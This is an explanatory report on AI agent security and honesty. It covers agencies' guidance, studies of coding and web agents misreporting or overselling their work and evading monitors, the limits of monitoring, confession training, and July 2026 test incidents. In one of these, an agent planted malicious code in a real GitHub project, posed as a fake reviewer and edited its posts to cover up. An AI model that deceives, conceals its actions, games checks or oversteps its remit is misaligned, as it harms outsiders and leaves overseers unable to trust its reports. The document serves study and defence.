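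Many of the agencies' recommendations would make sense if the agent were assumed to be hostile. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and they should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions require human approval, since an agent could classify its own action as harmless. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes.

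The ban on write access to logs appears under isolation, which classes the log as something to protect from the agent, like a sensitive database. Together with human review of deletion requests, the ban would have stopped the patch-installing agent in the agencies' scenario from clearing the firewall's records.

Yet the agencies also want agents to document themselves. They call for comprehensive documentation of an agent's actions and decision-making and want agents to show where the key parts of their answers came from. Software outside the agent can record its actions, but an account of why the agent chose them depends at least partly on what the model writes.

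The two requests are compatible as long as nobody treats the agent's account as proof. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs, and tools that flag differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did. Even a false report is then useful, because if an agent claims it made a backup, a reviewer can look for that backup in the storage system's records.

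## The case that most failures are mistakes and that people answer for them

Some engineers and lawyers accept most of the limits that the six agencies recommend but doubt that deceit explains much of what goes wrong. They think agents mostly fail because they misunderstand a task or try too hard to finish it. They argue that ordinary engineering discipline would have prevented the losses that became public, and that talk of rogue agents helps the people who gave the agents access escape blame.

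### Misunderstanding and excess zeal

*AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells login and access software, describes an agent that Anthropic uses during technical incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Anthropic's chat system and draft a report, but it could not change production. During one incident, it found the cause before any person arrived. Its assigned work was done, but it then asked another internal system, which could write code, to produce a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production.

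WorkOS points out that software that looks for disgruntled employees would have found nothing here, because the agent had no grudge or debts. The company recommends narrow tasks, checkpoints before irreversible actions, and credentials that expire when the task ends, none of which requires anyone to work out what the agent intended.

Records of ordinary use also contain many misunderstandings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then had the model discard those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. The agent misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes and went beyond the task in 10%. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the request. One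 developer asked for pagination, wanting numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. About 90% of the episodes wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage.

The most common failure, breaking an explicit instruction, occurred in 38% of episodes and fits the theory less well. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of these violations to a failure to follow instructions, which mostly restates the problem. An agent may lose track of an instruction or disregard it, and readers often can't tell which from a chat record.

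Another 23% of episodes involved an agent misreporting its own work. The real figure could be higher, because the method counts only failures that developers noticed and complained about, and a developer who believed a false report would not have complained. Failures became less frequent overall during the period, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work.

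### A million coding-agent runs

In the largest review, Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to analyse a million coding-agent tasks (Shah and Flynn, 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents*). The monitor reads the record of each run afterwards and passes anything suspicious to human reviewers. DeepMind then classifies each flagged event using a list of threats adapted from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Most flagged events did not stem from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misinterpreted its instructions or been overeager to reach the user's goal.

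This finding carries weight because DeepMind was looking for hostile behaviour. The monitor belongs to a programme that treats agents as potential insider threats. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* reports a similar result from another Google test. In May 2026, a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave, found no unprompted scheming by Gemini in a real internal deployment setting. Scheming or sabotage appeared in some tests, but only when the prompts encouraged agency, awareness of the situation or hidden goals.

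Shah and Flynn's announcement does not give the number of flagged events or the size of the majority, so "most" could mean 55% or 99%. More importantly, a monitor can flag only what it detects, and concealed actions are harder to detect than clumsy ones. Suppose agents make 1,000 serious mistakes and deliberately conceal 50 other harmful actions. A monitor that catches 80% of the mistakes and 10% of the concealed actions will flag 800 mistakes and five concealed actions. Concealed actions would then make up 0.6% of the flags but 4.8% of the harmful actions, and reviewing more runs with the same monitor would not correct this underestimate.

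DeepMind measures coverage, the share of activity it monitors, separately from recall, the share of misaligned behaviour the monitor catches. A million runs is impressive coverage, but to estimate recall, testers have to plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor finds. This works only for the kinds of misbehaviour they think of.

The classification might also count some hostile agents as mistaken, because DeepMind's monitoring currently relies on agents' visible reasoning, and a hostile agent's reasoning could read like a misunderstanding. The monitor is also an AI model. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who warns that oversight breaks down if a monitor protects the model it is watching. DeepMind's review is therefore a good reason to work on mistakes first, but it cannot show that concealment is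 rare.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked specifically for misconduct in 8,600 real sessions. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against written criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe rating. Part of the data came from SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, in which the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was, and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakened checks or reviews without permission.

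These rates don't measure scheming, because a case could count as severe for its consequences alone. But the criteria for severe overselling excluded cases where the agent seemed to believe what it said and had some basis for it, such as a misread test summary. In one session, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a faulty tool, and every reply came back blank. The agent invented the user's answers and saved the resulting decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. It is hard to call that a misunderstanding, though nothing suggests the agent was scheming.

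### Who takes the blame

After an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, an article on the legal site Mondaq argued that headlines about a rogue AI had obscured a series of preventable human failures. The agent had found a password that gave far more access than the password's purpose required. The deletion went through without a forced pause or human approval, and the backups were stored with the live data. Security specialists had recommended controls for all these weaknesses decades before AI agents existed. The article compares the agent to a contractor with too much access and no supervision.

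Several news outlets called the agent's later explanation a "confession", which implies that the agent was to blame. But an agent cannot compensate a customer or lose a professional licence, so if only the agent is blamed, nobody answers for the damage.

This is a strong reason to reject deployers' excuses, but it does little to show that they needn't plan for hostile agents. A company that gave one bookkeeper sole control of its accounts would still have to explain itself if the bookkeeper stole from it. An agent's deceit would excuse its deployer only if nobody could have expected it, which is hard to claim when the six security agencies have published warnings.

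Calling every failure an ordinary mistake can also shift blame from developers to deployers. The Mondaq article describes a lack of judgement as characteristic of the technology and places responsibility squarely on the governance around it. That is useful advice for deployers, but it puts little responsibility on a developer whose model ignores instructions, even though most deployers cannot retrain the model. It also does not explain why so many organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's surveys lack basic controls.

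### Singapore's framework

Singapore has turned much of this thinking into official guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them. The harms it lists are erroneous, unauthorised and biased actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. It discusses attackers who manipulate an agent, but its advice does not focus on agents that hide their own conduct. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable".

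The guidance begins with limiting risk in advance. An organisation estimates how much harm an agent could do, which depends on its access to sensitive data and whether its actions can be reversed. It also estimates the likelihood of failure, which rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside systems. The organisation then restricts the agent's tools, gives it a set procedure where possible, and prepares a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. As a rule, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

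IMDA makes people accountable by dividing the work among them. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, cybersecurity teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. Contracts should set out what outside suppliers are responsible for. If a supplier's product lacks features such as logs of tool calls, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less access.

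People should approve high-stakes and irreversible actions, and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. IMDA wants requests for approval to be short, and wants organisations to audit whether the approvals are effective. A reviewer who approves all requests within two seconds is probably not reading them. A May 2026 update suggested monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

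The technical controls include isolated environments for running code and strict formats for what an agent sends to a tool. Organisations should test whole workflows repeatedly, because an agent may handle the same task differently each time. They should then release the agent gradually, perhaps starting with experienced users or low-risk systems, and keep monitoring it.

Organisations should tell users what an agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact when it fails. Employees who work with agents need training on common failures and enough practice to keep their own skills. The May update adds that staff may otherwise be unable to run critical processes by hand when an agent breaks down.

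Keeping those skills is a form of resilience, the capacity to absorb a failure and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They treat alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as only one of many defences. They see institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. Their argument concerns society as a whole, but it suggests how to address missing controls. Companies that have known about least privilege for decades and still don't apply it may need different incentives and procedures more than another list of good practices.

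### Where the two views recommend different things

Narrow permissions and backups that the agent cannot reach help against both a confused agent and a hostile one. The choice between the two views matters more for the questions in the table.

| Question | Planning for error | Planning for hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write the log? | The agent may contribute if its notes help with debugging | Only people and software that the agent cannot control |
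| Does the agent's explanation count as evidence? | Yes, as a guide to what went wrong | Only if independent records support it, or if it counts against the agent |
| How should the deployer test safeguards? | With realistic tasks, unusual cases and repeated runs | Also by having a person or a model try to defeat them |
| How much friction is worth paying for? | Enough to reduce the expected cost of mistakes | Enough to limit the worst loss that the agent's access allows |

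Even a well-meaning agent can damage a log, for instance by deleting it while clearing disk space. IMDA already advises against giving agents write access to tables in sensitive databases unless strictly necessary, and an organisation could easily apply the same rule to its logs. The disagreement is about omissions. A careless agent leaves out entries more or less at random, so a reviewer still has a good chance of spotting the problem, whereas a hostile agent would leave out the entries that mattered. Having the software that runs the agent write every entry usually takes little effort.

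The agent's explanation is harder to replace. IMDA suggests logging an agent's plan and reasoning so that the user can evaluate and verify them, and after an honest mistake this may be the quickest way to find the cause. In the hypothetical staging example, the logged reasoning would show the developers that the agent had meant to delete "orders_old". But a hostile agent could write the same reasoning to cover up a deliberate deletion.

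Explanations can still be strong evidence against an agent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts it as a sign of flagrant misconduct when an agent acknowledges in its reasoning that a claim is false and makes the claim anyway. The absence of such an acknowledgement is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved well, so a deployer can use explanations to find faults without using them to clear the agent.

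Testing against an opponent matters because opponents look for the weakest point. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of ordinary mistakes in normal testing, and the ones it misses all involve one kind of action. An agent that knew about the gap could use only that kind of action and avoid detection every time. IMDA recommends red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, as a defence against cyber threats. An agent under an attacker's control is hostile in practice, so a deployer whose agent reads email from strangers needs such tests even if the deployer believes that AI models never scheme. For an agent that sees only trusted internal data, the case for such tests depends much more on doubts about the model itself.

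The most expensive disagreement is over how much to slow agents down with checks. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and arithmetic supports this if failures are mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 routine actions a month, one in 1,000 is wrong, and each error costs $500. If approving each action takes two minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, the company would spend about 333 hours and $13,300 a month to prevent at most $5,000 in losses. Now suppose the agent also takes 200 irreversible actions a month with the same error rate, and each error costs $50,000. Approving these actions would cost about $270 and could prevent an average of $10,000 in losses.

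The calculation fails for a hostile agent, which has no fixed error rate. If the agent made all 10,000 routine actions harmful before anyone noticed, the loss would be $5 million. Even then, an hourly cap on the agent's actions would limit the damage with far less delay than approving each one. But a deployer who planned only for occasional mistakes might see no need for the cap.

WorkOS accepts that overeagerness may not remain the main problem, because models may learn to recognise monitoring or to reason without writing anything down. It therefore recommends setting up task-specific identities and time-limited access now, since adding them in a hurry would be harder.

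## Do agents misreport what they have done?

Agents often misreport their work, mostly by making real work sound more complete than it was. In studies from 2026, the rate ranged from a few percent to more than 80%, largely because the researchers counted different things. Some examined every report, while others looked only at failed tasks or unfinished reviews. Clear evidence that an agent hid something on purpose is much rarer.

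### Honest mistakes

*Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of tests in which agents repair faulty computer systems, contains an unusually clear case of an agent misreporting its work by mistake. The researchers altered one task so that a process outside the agent's reach brought a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was resolved. The tool output shows that before each of these false reports, the agent had tested the database by writing to it, and the write happened to succeed in the moment before the fault returned. In 17 runs of the unaltered task, the agent fixed the fault and reported it correctly every time.

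A second test a few seconds later would probably have corrected the agent. The numbers are small and come from a single agent setup. The researchers were testing whether a false report could fool their grading software, not how often agents make this mistake.

Web agents also declare success too readily. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested agents on websites that were disrupted while the agents were using them. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of the disrupted runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of their declarations were also wrong. The disruptions were chosen to make the tasks hard, so agents should do better on ordinary websites.

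An agent that declares success on nearly every run may be doing so only to end the run, an ambiguity that also arose in *Done, But Not Sure*. Agents in that study rarely made false reports once they had completed more than three-quarters of a task, so the false reports were not near misses. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, had the opposite problem, failing to report success in 201 of the 399 runs in which it reached the goal. Poor judgement about when a task is finished would explain those failures, whereas deceit would not.

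*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent called Ash that reset an email account and then claimed to have deleted a secret, although the data was still directly recoverable. Ash also said it would reply only by email while posting the reply in a public chat channel. An agent trying to hide its reply would be unlikely to post it in public, so Ash probably misunderstood its tools. These case studies don't show how often agents misreport what they have done.

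### Overstated and invented work

In the most recent figures, which come from ordinary use, 37% of reports by coding agents contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found such claims in 162 of them, including 100 that contained two or more.

Few of the errors studied were pure invention. A separate collection contained 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 4% misstated what the agent had done or when. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the version the user was waiting for had not changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version, which was still running.

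Both agents had done real work, and a reviewer who checked only that the tests had passed or that the service was healthy would have accepted their reports. The reviewer also had to check which version each result applied to.

The 37% includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish them, so the rate could differ inside companies. The 4% is even less certain, because a user has to notice an invented action before objecting to it.

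OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, measures something closer to fabrication. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Every model could hold all the files in its working memory at once, and a file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. The table gives the results for six of the models.

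| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed to have read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |

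Grok would look like the most honest of these models in a test that counted only explicit false claims. But it usually did not mention the gap, which misleads a user almost as much.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users, unlike those told the review was complete, knew that someone still had to read the remaining files.

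Telling agents to use subagents led them to read more files, but it did not make them more candid about the files they missed. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% misled the user, depending on the model.

The main doubt is about the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and complicated partly because agents did not reliably make false claims on simpler ones. They also developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The rates they report therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, where skipping work saves the most effort.

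False reports were less common in customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families changed flights, issued refunds and fixed phones. A database showed whether each task had succeeded. Agents failed 1,730 tasks and falsely claimed success in 616 of them, or 36% of the failures and 6% of all conversations. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false.

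The rate of false success claims varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its reasoning traces, Qwen tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. A simple text search sorted the agents' closing messages into false claims and honest admissions, and its labels matched a human reader's on about 92% of a sample of 200.

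False claims made up a far smaller share of failures when the customer could check the result. They accounted for 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the phone service. The customer may have caught failures before the agent could close the conversation. However, Advani studied only one setting of this kind, with 15 false claims, so something else about the telecoms tasks could explain the difference.

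### The laboratories' own figures

The companies that build the models report rapid improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. But it also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a deployer instructs the model to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

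Anthropic's results for the previous version, Fable 5, were more specific. Digital Applied's (2026) review of that model's system card gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs in the study by Smyth and colleagues. Both figures could be correct, because an agent that summarises a short coding session honestly may still exaggerate how thoroughly it read a large set of files. Either figure alone would give a deployer a poor idea of what to expect.

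Laboratories have also measured invented tool use, in which a model writes out a command and its result without running anything. Smyth and colleagues cite an April 2025 investigation by the research group Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed actions it had never taken. A year later, Anthropic gave models requests that called for tools they did not have. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card. Rather than invent a result, Mythos Preview told the user that it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative.

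Individual cases still turned up after that. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists failures from Anthropic's assessment of that model. In one, the model said it was monitoring some code changes when it was not. In another, it fabricated a check of which model had produced a transcript.

These figures come from companies that train the models, design the tests and decide which results to publish. Comparisons between models on the same test are more informative than the rates themselves, unless the company trained the newer model on similar tests.

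### Omission and concealment

Agents leave a lot out of their reports, but usually not to hide it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked 4,799 questions about what had happened while agents worked on 37 software problems. The agents answered 94% correctly when asked directly. A second model answered 93% correctly when given the full record, but only 52% when given just the agents' reports. For 30 repairs that hidden tests had confirmed, its accuracy was still 35 percentage points lower with the reports than with the record.

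One agent working on the web framework Django discovered that, for some types of user account, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices. The agent did not explain in its progress reports when this would happen, so a supervisor who read them would not have known to ask about it.

Any report has to leave something out, and many of the questions concerned details that no supervisor would need. But when Xu and colleagues counted only the questions that two AI models both rated relevant to supervision, the gap was still 36 points. More than half of the missing information concerned matters that the reports mentioned too vaguely to be useful. The agents answered readily when asked, so they probably weren't deliberately concealing most of what was missing.

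Omission is more worrying when the agent has noticed a security problem. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted code that agents could set off during ordinary work, and it ran in 62 trials. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned a security problem, although some agents had shown awareness of it while working. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, but independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs.

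In two other trials, GPT-5.6 Luna removed or replaced visible traces of what had happened, but the independent logs kept the evidence. Luna may only have been tidying its workspace. The agents that made the three false denials may also have been guessing without having checked. The study provides good evidence that agents' reports can be wrong about security, but not that any agent set out to deceive.

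Researchers who want to observe concealment usually have to give the model a reason for it. *SchemeArena* (2026) describes stress tests that vary the pressure on an agent and look for covert action. Pressure sometimes led agents to plan covert action in their reasoning traces, but they did not always carry it out. Others acted covertly with no sign of it in the trace, so relying on the traces alone would miss some cases. The agents may also be responding to a scenario that strongly suggests scheming, and may never meet anything similar in actual use.

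Detected concealment is extremely rare in real use. *Section 4a* of the same notes on Mythos Preview's system card reports that Anthropic found the model taking a forbidden action and trying to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Even at that rate, ten million interactions could include up to 100 cases. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's internal monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model did work around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It appeared to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

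OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover other misconduct as well as concealment. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers told it to. Those tests measured ability rather than inclination, but they make a fall in flags harder to interpret.

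### Why training might produce false reports

A model can learn to exaggerate without intending to deceive. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which scores attempts at a task and makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a confident account of a half-finished job may score higher than a candid one. Smyth and colleagues point out that such a grader would penalise honesty. OpenAI similarly attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

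The habit could also develop under an accurate grader. If every training task is easy enough for the model to finish, an agent that has learned to do the work and then report it will behave exactly like one that has learned to report success whatever happened. The two will behave differently only when a deployer gives them a job long enough to make skipping some of it attractive.

Nobody has yet shown which of these mechanisms produced the results on OverclaimBench, and their remedies differ. A grader that can see the full record would help with the first, while the second also calls for training on tasks that the agent sometimes fails to finish.

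A single score for the whole task is similarly flawed because it rewards every step of a successful attempt, even a false statement in the report that did not contribute to the success.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions is the strongest evidence that developers can make self-reports more reliable. The model gives its main answer, then writes a separate confession about how it behaved. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that OpenAI separated the reward for an honest confession from the reward for the task.

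Suppose an agent skips a third of the files in a review, and a grader gives 10 points to a review that looks complete and 6 to one that admits a gap. With a single score, the agent loses 4 points by admitting the gap. If a confession is scored separately, the agent keeps its 10 points for the review even when it confesses, and it can earn, say, 5 more if the confession is accurate.

This can work even if the second grader often misses violations, because an admission makes a violation easier to find, while a denial earns points only if the grader finds nothing. If the grader catches 70% of violations without help and can always confirm an admission, an agent earns an average of 1.5 points for denying a violation and 5 for admitting it. However, if the grader could never detect the violation, a denial would also earn 5 points, so the agent would have no reward-based reason to confess.

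OpenAI reported a low rate of false negatives, cases where the model misbehaved but did not admit it in its confession. A low rate would be useful to a deployer, because getting a confession takes far less work than having a person read the activity log. But the rate covers only misbehaviour that the researchers could identify independently.

A deployer who worries about a hostile agent needs to know whether confessions would reveal something the agent wanted to hide. Some related work is encouraging. In Self-Report Fine-Tuning, after researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, the models also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Anthropic took a group of models that state things they believe to be false and tested ways of making them honest. Training on general examples of honesty and prompting for honesty worked best.

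A confession is still a self-report by the model that misbehaved, so there is good reason to doubt it. Scoring confessions separately removes the penalty for confessing during training, but an agent that wants to keep its access would still have a reason to stay silent afterwards, or to confess to minor faults and omit the serious one.

*Split Personality Training* tries to reduce another risk, that training a model to confess will change how it does its ordinary work. It puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small add-on that is switched off during normal tasks, so training the adapter cannot affect the main model's behaviour. An honest version of the model can then question the main model, which does not have to be honest all the time. However, the adapter might still fail to recognise or reveal everything the main model knows.

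An earlier attempt at honesty training had limited effects outside the situations it targeted. To correct o3's false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work but still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Those reviews were long but could be completed, and learning to admit that a task is impossible might not teach an agent to admit that it stopped early. OverclaimBench also did not include a separate confession step, so its results do not show that confession training fails.

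### Why test rates do not carry over to ordinary use

Test conditions can raise or lower the measured rate of false reports. To see enough of them to study, researchers often need difficult or unusual tasks, such as the intricate file reviews and disrupted websites. A company whose agents mostly do short, routine jobs should therefore expect fewer false reports. Studies of ordinary use avoid this problem, but researchers often cannot establish what happened because nobody can restore the original systems and check.

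Models may know they are being tested, a concern the six security agencies also raise. This usually lowers the rate of misreporting, so high rates are more convincing than low ones. Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts to make their test less obvious, and argue that if models exaggerate more when they think nobody is watching, the rates measured in the study are too low. Whether or not the models knew they were being tested, they made the false claims in the study's records.

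An agent that never cheats in a test may still cheat in other settings. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that OpenAI's Astra never cheated in a test that tempted it to do so on hard problems. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents cheated, was not encouraged that several specific kinds of misconduct had fallen from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to almost none in Astra. Astra may have become more honest in general, or it may have learned how to behave in situations like the test. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI expanded its system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It cited awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring as reasons for caution.

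Anthropic's count, like DeepMind's review of a million coding tasks, can't include concealment that succeeds. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 one of the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The monitored rate of below 0.001% therefore measures how often Anthropic caught a model concealing something, and the true rate could be higher by an unknown amount.

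## How the agent incidents of July 2026 were detected and reconstructed

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests attacked outsiders in two separate incidents, one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, and the other at OpenAI. Both organisations had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but it was general security monitoring that raised the alarm, up to three days after the misconduct began at AISI and eight days after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Staff then used the transcripts to work out what had happened.

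### The fake reviewer on GitHub

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that another agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

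That agent's run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding writes in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional scenario and found coincidental matches with a real open-source project. It wrongly concluded that compromising the project would help it enter the simulated network. It used the code-sharing site GitHub to send the project a bug fix containing hidden malicious code.

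Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to work on, noticed the code and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) checked his account of what followed against archived messages and emails. The agent denied that anything was wrong, then created a second account in the name of an invented German engineer and used it to agree that the code was clean. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The project's maintainer rejected the change.

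After Demir challenged it, the agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and described the malicious code as an accidental leftover. GitHub stores the discussion but lets users edit their own posts, so the agent could change part of the receiving system's record with only an ordinary user's permissions. AISI found the edits when it reviewed the run.

### A network alert and an hour to contain it

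On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious submission. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

The speed of that discovery suggests that the transcript already contained what the team needed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so nobody had a reason to look until the agent happened to use a suspicious network. By then Demir had recognised the attack, since the agent was still running when it argued with him. The malicious code failed because two people outside AISI were careful. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human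 vigilance.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. The runs contained 212,840 messages, according to Gooding. AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts from past evaluations.

### AISI's caveats

The test conditions made the attack easier. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising under those conditions, in a blog post that also reproduces parts of AISI's technical report (Willison, 2026). Open access explains how an agent could reach a stranger's project, but not why it would invent a reviewer to deceive the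 stranger. No one had told the agents either to deceive people or not to.

Some of the tasks were also misconfigured. In the two most serious runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended way into the network, and the agent concluded that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but agents in some other runs also broke rules when they had the correct instructions. AISI observed only a small number of events and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

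AISI was also unsure what the agent believed. The reasoning trace is unusually good evidence of deceit, because it includes a plan to delay the second account's comment so that the support would look independent. But the trace is contradictory about whether the agent thought it was deceiving a real person. At one point the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test.

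Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Editing the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express). In its reasoning, the model often concluded that the target was simulated, but for invalid reasons.

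In these recreations the targets were simulated, so the model reached a correct conclusion for bad reasons, though it may have used clues that do not appear in its reasoning. But the same kind of reasoning had appeared in July, when the targets were real. The October results make it much harder to justify taking the July trace at face value and classing the attack as an honest misunderstanding. They also raise doubts about any review that uses visible reasoning to separate mistakes from misconduct, as Google DeepMind's does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

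In its own analysis, Anthropic replayed the original transcript from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attack was therefore repeatable, at least from that starting point.

### AISI's three lessons

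AISI drew three lessons for itself and other evaluators. Evaluators should have to justify internet access each time and control it closely. They should monitor evaluations in real time and be able to block out-of-scope actions. They should also design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, so that containment does not depend on the model's restraint.

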